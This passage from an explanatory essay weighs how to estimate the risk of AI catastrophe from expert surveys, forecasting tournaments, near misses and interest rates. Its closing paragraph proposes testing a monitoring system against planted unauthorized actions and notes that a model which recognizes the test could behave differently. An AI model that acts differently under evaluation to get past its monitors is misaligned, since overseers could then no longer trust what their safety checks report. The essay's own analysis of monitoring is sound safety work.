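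A median doesn't show how much people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The organizers had chosen people who disagreed, so this gap of more than 160-fold is larger than the usual spread. But it shows that well-informed people can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

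Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey described in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical precautions. The list includes inequality and environmental damage, so "catastrophic" must mean something broader here than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5 percent chance of each would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one. The experts may believe that, or they may have judged each risk separately without working out the combined chance.

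Forecasters' records on other questions help somewhat in judging their probabilities of catastrophe. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to be settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6 percent.

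People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the results, but they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

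These mistakes matter because the experts' estimates of catastrophe risk depend heavily on the speed of progress. Someone who accepts the median figures for each scenario should put the risk by 2050 at about 2 percent if they give the rapid scenario a 25 percent chance, and at about 4 percent if they give it a 75 percent chance. Past underestimates of progress are a reason to move toward the higher figure, but they are not evidence that the 5 percent estimate for the rapid scenario is too low.

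The tournament did not directly help with that. Forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks. Scoring the catastrophe forecasts themselves won't settle much either. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 0 if the event does not happen. If there is no catastrophe by 2030, a forecast of 1 percent will score 0.0001 and one of 0.08 percent will score 0.0000006, both close to the perfect score of 0.

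### What these sources add to the incident record

Repeated sampling adds the most evidence because it can reveal a danger before it causes any incident, but it works only for behavior that researchers can specify and test. Near misses provide evidence from further along the path to catastrophe, though for AI the probabilities of the later steps are still largely guesses. Interest rates could in principle combine the private beliefs of millions of people, but economists cannot yet separate fear of catastrophe from everything else that moves rates.

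Forecasters can use near misses and prices, as well as arguments about how AI works and any inside knowledge they have, so their estimates are not independent of the other evidence. If a forecaster raises an estimate after reading about a near miss, someone who counts both the near miss and the higher estimate is counting the same evidence twice and will overstate the risk.

Testing safeguards directly would probably narrow the estimates most. Historical data accumulates only one year at a time, but a developer could plant 300 unauthorized actions in a week of ordinary AI activity and count how many the monitoring system catches. If it caught all 300, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate for actions of that kind. Analysts could then use that figure for one of the missing steps in a near-miss calculation. The bound would not apply to kinds of action the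 developer had not planted, or to a model that could recognize the test and behave differently.
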